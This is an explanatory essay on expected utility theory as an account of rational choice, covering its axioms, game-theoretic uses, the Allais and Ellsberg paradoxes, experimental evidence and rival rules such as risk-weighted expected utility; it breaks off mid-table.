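# Expected utility theory as an account of rational agency, and the alternatives to it

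## What does it mean to say that a rational agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility and takes one that ranks highest. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Economists use the theory to model decisions under risk, many philosophers treat it as the standard account of rational choice, and game theorists build on it to study people whose results depend on one another's decisions. It also underlies much of rational choice theory, which explains social behaviour as the result of individuals each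 choosing what is best by their own preferences and beliefs.

### From money to utility

The theory began as a correction to a simpler rule. In the mid-seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and Christiaan Huygens worked out how to price games of chance by their expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In Huygens' example, a man hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and the chance for someone else to pick a hand is worth five shillings.

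Ivan Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* recounts an early problem for this rule. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice game with an infinite expected payoff, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin game. The player receives one écu if the first tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. Each further toss adds half an écu to the expected payoff, so the rule implies that the game is worth any price. Cramer replied that people of good sense value money by the use they can make of it, and that a hundred million gives more satisfaction than ten million, but not ten times as much. He suggested that one way to capture this is to treat the value of a sum as its square root. The coin game then has a value of about 1.71, which is the value of just under three écus.

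Suppose again that utility is the square root of the number of dollars, and that someone can either have $40 for certain or toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. The toss has an expected payoff of $50, so if she maximised expected money, she would toss. But the sure $40 has a utility of 6.32, while the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so to maximise expected utility she takes the $40. She would take any sure sum above $25, since $25 has a utility of 5. She is cautious only because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first $50 adds 7.07 to her utility and the next $50 adds only 2.93.

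For any option A with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ, which occur with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x.

The coin toss is a lottery, an option whose outcomes come with stated probabilities. In most choices the probabilities aren't given, and decision theorists describe the options as acts. An act's outcome depends on the state of the world, meaning the relevant facts outside the agent's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, for a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, her utility is 0 if it rains and she gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't and she walks dry and unburdened. Taking the umbrella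 has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The calculation is the same whether the probabilities are objective chances, the walker's own degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that her evidence warrants.

If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The theory therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes, and someone has to explain where those sizes come from.

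### Reading utilities off preferences

The usual explanation starts from preference. To prefer B to A is to consider B more desirable or choiceworthy, and to be indifferent is to consider them equally so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the idea of using lotteries as a measuring instrument.

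A woman has three job offers, which she ranks as best, middling and worst. She can choose the middling job for certain, or a lottery that gives her the best job with some probability and the worst job otherwise. She will prefer the lottery if it is nearly certain to give her the best job, but not if it is nearly certain to give her the worst. At some probability in between, she will be indifferent. If that probability is 70%, and we assign the worst job a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the middling job must have a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

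The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. If the worst job were assigned 20 and the best 120, the middling one would get 90, which is still seven tenths of the way up. Utility is therefore said to be unique up to positive linear transformation, and an outcome has no absolute amount of it. Comparing two people's utilities also requires further assumptions, because two people might have all the same preferences, including those over lotteries, while one loves the top option and the other considers it merely the least bad.

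### The axioms and the two theorems

The job example takes for granted that the woman values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, removed that assumption in their 1944 book on the theory of games. They started from four conditions on preference, the axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
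- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it keeps that ranking when each of them is mixed, in the same proportion, with a chance of some third thing.

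Continuity guarantees that the woman with the job offers has an indifference point. It also implies that some small enough risk of death is worth running for $10. This is less implausible than it may look, since people do cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out. Independence is easiest to see in a draw where a winning ticket brings a prize the ticket holder has chosen and a losing ticket brings a fixed consolation. The holder's choice of prize should not depend on what the consolation is.

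Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. To say that an agent "maximises" expected utility is to describe the pattern of her preferences. A theorist can describe her this way whenever her preferences satisfy the axioms, even if she never calculates anything.

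Their theorem covers only lotteries whose probabilities are given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage began with preferences among acts and assumed no probabilities. His six axioms include completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence and requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states in which both lead to the same outcome. He proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms ranks acts as if she maximised expected utility, using a utility function and a single set of probabilities for the states.

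Savage infers probabilities from preferences between bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays £100 if event E happens to one that pays £100 if event F happens, Savage counts her as believing E to be more probable. The method thus derives both beliefs and desires from a single set of preferences, but it requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including the "act" that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

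### What the theory is for, and what utility measures

Neither theorem settles how the theory should be used, and people have used it in three ways. One is as advice that a rational person ought to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Savage had this use in mind when he wrote that he would use his postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency". Another is to predict what people will choose, whether or not they reason this way. A choice can count against the theory as a prediction without counting against it as advice. Moscati imagines a man for whom buying a lottery ticket has an expected utility of about −1. The man may agree that buying it is not sensible and buy it anyway.

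The remaining use of the theory is to interpret what people do. From the 1970s, David Lewis and other philosophers took it to be a formal version of the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by what they want and believe. Utility represents what a person wants, probability represents what she believes, and the formula represents how the two combine.

Interpretation of this kind presupposes that utility measures something in the agent, which decision theorists dispute. On one reading, utility only summarises a person's choices, so it cannot explain them. Savage held that preferring one act to another means that one would choose it if only those two were available, and he wanted to avoid any reliance on introspection. On this reading, saying that someone took the $40 because it had more utility for her amounts to saying that she chose it because she is someone who chooses such things.

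On the other reading, utility measures a real strength of desire that exists before the choice and helps produce it. Cramer thought of money in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers and decision theorists now at least take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. But the theorems guarantee only that there are numbers that reproduce the agent's ranking of lotteries, not that these numbers measure strength of desire. A person might settle for $25 instead of the coin toss because further dollars matter less and less to her, or because she dislikes gambling as such, and the square-root curve would fit her equally well either way.

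Neither reading makes the maximiser selfish. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but leave open what they are about. Someone can prefer giving to charity over spending the same money on lavish dinners, or prefer to die rather than let his child die, and still satisfy every axiom. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that describing a person's psychology requires several rankings. One would reflect narrow self-interest, another would add sympathy for others, and a third would reflect commitments that may run against her interests. The idea that expected utility theory describes egoists owes much to economists' models, which very often add an assumption that the theory itself does not make, that people care only about their own gains. That assumption may be right or wrong in a given setting.

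The theory's neutrality about ends goes back to David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions. In his view, reason can correct a person's false beliefs and find the means to what she wants, but it cannot tell her what to want for its own sake. In *Rational Choice* (1991), the economist Robert Sugden traces modern economics back to this view, though he doubts that it can justify axioms as strong as Savage's.

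### When the outcome depends on someone else

Whether it rains does not depend on who has brought an umbrella, but another person may think about what we are likely to do and act accordingly. Game theory is the study of such situations, and its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices, A and B, in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is called defecting. In each box of the table, the first number is A's utility and the second is B's.

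| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Let q be A's probability that B will cooperate, and assume that q is the same whichever option A chooses. Defecting has an expected utility of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, and cooperating has 3q, which is smaller for every value of q. B is in the same position. So two maximisers of expected utility both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

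Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players are defecting and one switches to cooperation, her payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that the numbers do not matter, provided that each player ranks the four results in this order. The argument does not require selfish players either. Two aid workers, each devoted to the villages in her own charge, could face the same payoffs.

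Many games have no dominant strategy. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, will pass safely if both steer left or if both steer right. Each of these pairs of choices is a Nash equilibrium, and neither direction dominates the other. Which way one driver should steer depends on which way she expects the other to steer, and his choice depends in turn on what he expects of her.

Game theorists usually analyse such reasoning by assuming common knowledge of rationality. Something is common knowledge when each player knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In Sugden's formulation, the players have common knowledge of the game, of the fact that each maximises expected utility while treating the other's possible strategies as uncertain events, and of every theorem that can be proved about the game. If reasoning from these premises singles out one strategy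 for each player, each can follow the other's reasoning and foresee the result. Each strategy must therefore be a best reply to the other, so the pair must be a Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium need not be singled out by such reasoning. The two drivers, for example, have two equilibria, and common knowledge of rationality gives them no reason to pick either.

When players move in turn, the assumption supports backward induction, which means solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the beginning. Sugden illustrates this with a short version of the Centipede game, in which each player's utility is money. A can stop at once, in which case nobody gets anything, or pay £1 to a bank, which then gives £10 to B. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives £10 to A. In the last move, A can stop, or pay another £1 so that B gets another £10.

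At the last move, A gets £9 if he stops and £8 if he goes on, so he will stop. B can foresee this, so she knows that she will get £10 if she stops at her turn and £9 if she goes on. She will therefore stop too. A foresees that, so at the first move he compares £0 with a loss of £1, and he stops. Both leave with nothing, although they could have had £9 each if each had gone on once.

Sugden doubts that this argument is coherent. Whether A should stop depends on what would happen if he went on, which depends on what B would then think. She would have just seen A do something that, according to the argument, a rational player never does, so she might reasonably decide that he is not rational. If she then thought there was more than a one in ten chance that A would pay again at the last move, she would do better to go on herself, and A's opening payment would have been a good investment. The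 premises cover only rational players, so they do not specify what to expect of irrational ones. Sugden concludes that in some games common knowledge of rationality cannot be assumed. He also notes that Savage's framework never allowed for opponents, because it requires events to be described without reference to the agent's options, and "my opponent plays this strategy in this game" does refer to them. A prisoner's dilemma played only once avoids these difficulties because dominance alone determines what each player should do.

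### How economists came to presuppose it

Daniel Bernoulli published the original version of expected utility theory in 1738. Economists took it up only in the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons and others supposed that all pleasures and pains lie on a single scale. By the 1930s economists were embarrassed by this psychology. *Rationality in Economics* describes how Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand in 1934 without measurable utility, and how Paul Samuelson soon afterwards proposed to work from the preferences people reveal in their choices. Expected utility theory needs more than a ranking of outcomes, and by the early 1940s few economists supported it.

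Von Neumann and Morgenstern changed this by deriving the missing measurements from preferences. In the spring of 1950, Samuelson wrote three papers against their axioms within a few weeks, but by 1952 he was a firm supporter. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, reconstructs this change of mind from Samuelson's correspondence with Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak. The theory then dominated the economics of individual decisions under risk until the 1990s.

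Game theory spread the same picture of the agent to other disciplines, where the prisoner's dilemma alone was the subject of more than a thousand articles in the 1960s and 1970s. Within economics, this picture became almost a test of what counts as an explanation. Sugden observed in 1991 that mainstream economists regard a theory that does not start from individuals' rational choices as suspect until someone has supplied its "microfoundations". Since the 1970s, experiments in which people break the axioms have prompted a series of rival models. None has won the agreement that expected utility once had, and expected utility remains the primary model in finance and game theory.

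## What does the theory assume about the agent, and do people fit it?

Anyone who uses expected utility theory to describe people assumes that they meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, some of which are harder to satisfy than they look.

Transitivity is hard to reject as a principle, but people can easily violate it. Suppose a tenant prefers the larger of two flats when their rents are similar and the cheaper one when they aren't. She prefers 45 square metres at $950 a month to 40 at $900, and 50 at $1,000 to 45 at $950, because a $50 difference seems too small to matter. But a $100 difference matters to her, so she prefers 40 square metres at $900 to 50 at $1,000. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle. No utilities can represent them, since the smallest flat would need a higher utility than itself.

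Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite value. Pascal argued that eternal life with God is infinitely valuable, so any chance of it justifies wagering that God exists. Suppose someone who agrees must choose between a pleasant earthly life and a gamble that leads either to heaven or to a worse life. She prefers the gamble if it offers any chance of heaven and the pleasant life if it offers none. This violates continuity, which requires that some probability of heaven make her indifferent between the two.

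Finite utilities also cause trouble if they have no upper limit. The coin game that Cramer analysed again has infinite expected value if the prizes double in utility instead of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares games of this kind with a variant, the Petrograd game, in which every prize is slightly larger. The variant is better however the coin falls, yet both games have the same infinite expected utility.

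### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness requires a person to prefer one option in every pair or be indifferent between the two. A student choosing between careers in nursing and furniture making may think about both for months and prefer neither. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent, so the two careers must have the same utility for her.

Philosophers check this with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better to see whether that breaks the tie. Suppose the nursing job now pays an extra $500 a year, and the student prefers it to the same job without the $500. If she was indifferent between ordinary nursing and furniture making, she must now prefer the better-paid nursing to furniture making. But she may well find the choice as hard as before. In that case she was never indifferent between the careers, and she didn't prefer either one,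 so her preferences are incomplete.

One reply is that the student does have a preference but hasn't discovered it yet. This is plausible if she knows little about the two careers, but less so if she knows both well and doesn't know how to weigh caring for patients against making things with her hands.

Economists who define preference by choice reply that she will have to take one of the careers, and whichever she takes is the one she prefers. On this definition, anyone who cannot avoid choosing satisfies completeness. But her choices may then form a circle, which violates transitivity. She might pick ordinary nursing over furniture making on one day and furniture making over the better-paid nursing job on another, although she would always take the better-paid nursing job over the ordinary one.

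### What the agent must know and want

The axioms concern preferences among options that someone has already listed. In one of Savage's examples, a cook making an omelette has one more egg, which may be rotten. To apply the theory, she needs to list the possible states (the egg is fresh or it is rotten), her acts, and the outcome of each act in each state. If she lists only "add the egg" and "leave it out", she can use expected utility to decide which is better, but not to discover that she could first break the egg into a saucer and look at it. The theory assumes that she has already thought of everything relevant.

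Even with ten states and ten outcomes, Savage's agent has ten billion acts to rank. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but her preferences over all these acts must be as consistent as if she had. Savage accepted that nobody could plan a whole life this way, and he intended the theory for small, well-defined problems.

The theory also assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same from one comparison to the next. A utility function summarises many comparisons, and nobody can make them all at once. If a woman's attitude to her job offers changes between questions, a theorist who combines her answers will get utilities that don't match her preferences at any time.

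Finally, the theory assumes that an agent values an act only for its possible outcomes. If a mother has one treat and two children, and would be equally happy for either child to have it, then tossing a coin for the treat has the same expected utility as giving it to one of them. But many parents would rather toss the coin, because that is fair. The usual defence is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "she gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "she gets the treat because I picked her". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors allow this and count every fact about the situation that matters to the agent as part of the outcome.

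This defence creates two problems. First, Savage's method would require the mother to rank impossible acts, such as one in which a child gets the treat after a fair toss even though nobody tosses a coin. Second, if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever someone appears to break an axiom, they can make almost any choice consistent with the theory, which then predicts very little.

### The Allais choices

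The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) presents a version in which a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

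It helps to think of each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, as Savage did:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (first choice) | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| **B** (first choice) | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| **C** (second choice) | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| **D** (second choice) | $0 | $5m | $0 |

If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

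Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

This is the earlier inequality with its sides reversed, so no utility function can satisfy both.

The kind of caution Cramer described does not explain the common answers. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $5 million at 1, a person should take the certain million only if its utility is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A very cautious person might well value it that highly, but then she should also prefer C to D. The two choices differ only in the table's last column, where tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Independence therefore requires her to ignore that column, but people who give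 the common answers care that it makes the million certain under A.

One might defend these answers by redescribing an outcome. If she chooses B and draws ticket 1, she gets nothing when she could have had a certain million, and she may expect to regret this far more than drawing ticket 1 after choosing D. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. But this defence works only for people who anticipate such regret, so it doesn't cover someone who cares only about the money and still likes certainty.

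The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory as a rival account of how people choose, made a related pattern famous in 1979. Most of their subjects preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This is called the common-ratio pattern because both chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. If the utility of nothing is 0, the expected utilities are also a quarter of what they were, so their order stays the same. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain 3,000 must therefore also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

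### Ellsberg's urn

The agent knows every probability in the Allais choices, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent chooses between two bets on its colour and then between two more.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
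|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet on red** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Bet on black** | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| **Bet on red or yellow** | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| **Bet on black or yellow** | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer to bet on red rather than on black, and on black or yellow rather than on red or yellow. Let r, b and y be the probabilities that such a person gives to the three colours, and set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. The expected utility of each bet is then the probability of winning it. Her first preference implies that r > b, and her second implies that b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. So she would have to consider black both less and more probable than red.

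Ellsberg's problem differs from Allais's in that the common answers fit no probabilities, rather than no utilities. This is true however much the person choosing values $100, as long as she prefers it to nothing. She knows that the bet on red wins with a probability of one third and the bet on black or yellow with a probability of two thirds. She probably avoids the other two bets because their chances of winning depend on the unknown mixture. But Savage's theorem gives every agent a single, exact probability for each event, so it cannot distinguish a known chance of one third from a chance that might be anything from zero to two thirds. Some rival decision rules can.

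### Do people mean to break the axioms?

A person who gives the common answers to Allais's problem may care about certainty in a way that expected utility theory leaves out, or she may not have noticed how the two choices are related. Savage gave the common answers when he first met the problem, then changed his mind about the second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. Their 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. The rules included transitivity, independence, stochastic dominance (take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize)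 and consistency (given the same two lotteries again, choose the same one). To check whether subjects would accept any rule they were shown, the experimenters also offered reversed versions, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". Subjects selected the genuine axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

The subjects then answered 33 questions about particular lotteries. Afterwards they saw, side by side, each case where their answers conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change their answers, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was.

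| | Selected the rule | Of these, broke it at least once | Conflicts in which they changed their answers | Conflicts in which they dropped the rule | Conflicts they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| **Transitivity** | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| **Independence** | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| **Stochastic dominance** | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

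Nielsen and Rehbeck picked questions that had produced violations in earlier experiments, and asked more questions about some axioms than others, so their violation rates do not estimate how often people break the axioms in ordinary life. Still, selecting an axiom did not help people follow it. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

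Across all six axioms in the study, when subjects' answers conflicted with an axiom, they changed their answers to fit it 47% of the time and dropped the axiom only 13% of the time. For transitivity and consistency, this is good evidence that most violations were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. It also means that nearly half of those who wanted to choose the same way every time failed to do so, which counts against the assumption that people have settled preferences.

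The case for independence is weaker, because subjects revised their choices to fit it in only about a third of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck then repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. Subjects whose choices conflicted with independence changed them to fit it 31% of the time, and those who had selected the reversed version of the rule changed their choices to fit that version equally often. Some of the revisions may therefore reflect a willingness to go along with whatever rule one has already picked. The more reflective subjects were also no keener to revise their choices. Subjects with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to give up independence, while those with above-average scores did the two about equally often.

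But people who left their violations of independence alone did not necessarily think the axiom over and reject it. They left violations of stochastic dominance alone just as often, and hardly anyone can want a lottery that offers a worse chance of every good prize. Both axioms involve mixtures of lotteries, which may be hard to follow even with an explanation on the screen. Tiredness may also have contributed.

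The experiment has nothing to add on completeness. Subjects had to pick one lottery from every set, so nobody could report having no preference.

### Taking the risk out of a lottery

If people break the axioms because lotteries are hard to evaluate, they should make similar errors about things that are equally hard to evaluate but involve no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* by asking people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes each contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the subject would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the subject would receive the average of all the boxes. This was a certain $22.50, so the mirror was worth exactly that amount whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

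The 184 subjects in Oprea's main experiment valued the lotteries as earlier studies had led him to expect. On average, they valued a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50, and with losses they erred the other way. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Someone with Cramer's square-root curve would not show it, since she would value every chance of a gain below its expected payoff. Prospect theory attributes the pattern to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But the subjects misvalued the mirrors in the same directions, and overall the pattern was about 97% as strong as with lotteries. Those who erred most about lotteries also tended to err most about mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. In a further test with university students and five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker overall and about 82%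 as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

Oprea concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value. His results also bear on whether people have settled preferences. Changing how subjects stated their valuations moved their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

The main dispute is over whether the subjects understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and found that 75% of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of the remaining 25% valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of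 $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also points out that careless answers can resemble the fourfold pattern, because someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will usually overvalue a prospect worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the questions were there to train the subjects, who improved with practice. Even among subjects who answered every question correctly, he finds that the *average* valuation of mirrors errs in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and that errors about lotteries and mirrors remain correlated. His critics had looked at the median. The two findings can both be true. If just over half of these subjects value a mirror exactly right, the median shows no error, but the rest can still pull the average to one side. Random answers would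 also pull the average in the direction of the fourfold pattern, so the average alone can't show that people value lotteries and mirrors by the same faulty method.

Other evidence is mixed too. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between simple pairs of mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people treated the two very differently. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, applied a separate test of whether the subjects could express their valuations sensibly. In that test, 55% of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and those who passed valued the mirrors much closer to their true worth. Difficulty probably accounts for some of the fourfold pattern, but nobody has yet shown how much. Oprea did not test the Allais choices, so any lesson about them is indirect.

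Neither side in this dispute defends expected utility theory as an accurate description of how people choose. Careful people do depart from it under risk if Oprea's critics are right, but if Oprea is right, people often fail to work out what an option is worth, and a theory that explains their choices by assigning them different preferences will miss the cause. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that the two accounts are compatible, since complexity may be part of why people weight probabilities as prospect theory describes. He also recalls that Kahneman and Tversky never presented this pattern as rational and expected it to have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

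Allais, however, thought that a rational person could give his answers, and experiments of this kind cannot show whether he or Savage was right. Frequent violations of independence count against the theory as a prediction of how people choose, but not as advice on how to choose. The axiom's popularity is not much evidence for it either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of subjects selected independence, but they did so when the lotteries were coloured circles, before they had seen what it required in a particular case. Someone who has followed the subtraction step by step, and still wants the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, has not overlooked anything. Showing that she is mistaken would require an argument for independence.

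## Is it irrational to break the axioms?

Philosophers and economists have devised decision rules that each give up one of the axioms. Some allow a rational person to give Allais's answers. Others permit the common answers to Ellsberg's problem, or allow someone to have no preference between two careers. The main argument against these rules is that a person who breaks an axiom can make a series of choices that each look right to her and end up with something worse, by her own standards, than she could have had.

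### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Expected utility theory can represent a dislike of gambling only by treating each further gain as if it mattered less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would enjoy a second cup of coffee as much as the first, but prefers one cup for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. To represent her as maximising expected utility, we have to assign less utility to the second cup than to the first, although she values them equally.

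Explaining all caution by utility also has odd consequences at higher stakes. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone who maximises expected utility would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility, which represents this kind of caution separately from utility. To calculate it, we list an option's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent will get at least that much. We then add each further step up in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely she is to get that far:

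REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and r is the agent's risk function, where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1, and r never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In an example from Neth, Bob values every cent equally but will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, so his r(½) is 0.1.

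A woman facing the Allais choices might have the risk function r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| | Calculation | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** ($1m for certain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** (89% $1m, 10% $5m, 1% nothing) | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| **C** (11% $1m) | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
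| **D** (10% $5m) | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

She chooses A and D, as many people do, while a maximiser of expected utility with the same utilities would choose B and D. The extra 1% chance of nothing matters more to her in the first choice, where it lowers the weight on getting at least a million from 1 to 0.9801. That loss is larger than the 0.01 she gains from the chance of $5 million. In the second choice, the extra 1% lowers that weight only from 0.0121 to 0.01.

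Two people can also value the same coin toss equally but have different risk functions. Someone with Cramer's square-root utility values a fair toss for $100 or nothing at $25, and so does someone who values every dollar equally and has the risk function p². They agree about every gamble between one prize and nothing. But if the toss pays $200 or $100, the first person values it at about $146 and the second at $125. Buchak proved that preferences satisfying her axioms determine an agent's probabilities, risk function and utilities, apart from the zero and unit of utility.

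Her axioms replace the sure-thing principle with weaker conditions. One resembles that principle but applies only when the options being compared rank the states in the same order from worst to best. In the Allais table, ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 under B but more under C, so this condition does not connect the two choices.

Giving up independence has some strange results. The person who values every dollar equally is indifferent between $25 and the toss for $100. Suppose another fair coin decides which of these she gets. She then has a quarter chance of nothing, a half chance of $25 and a quarter chance of $100. This gamble is worth 0.75² × $25 + 0.25² × $75 = $18.75 to her, so she would pay to avoid tossing a coin between two things she values equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory mentions a rival proposal by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy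 Williamson (2024), under which she would stay indifferent.

### Choosing without exact probabilities

Ellsberg's urn calls for a different rule, because the agent does not know the probabilities. One proposal is to consider every assignment of probabilities that fits her evidence, work out each bet's expected utility under each assignment, and compare the bets by the lowest figure. Economists call this maximin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it axioms in 1989. The probability of red is one third, while that of black may be anything from zero to two thirds. If the utility of $100 is 1 and that of nothing is 0, the bets have these values:

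| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on red** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Bet on black** | 0 | 2/3 |
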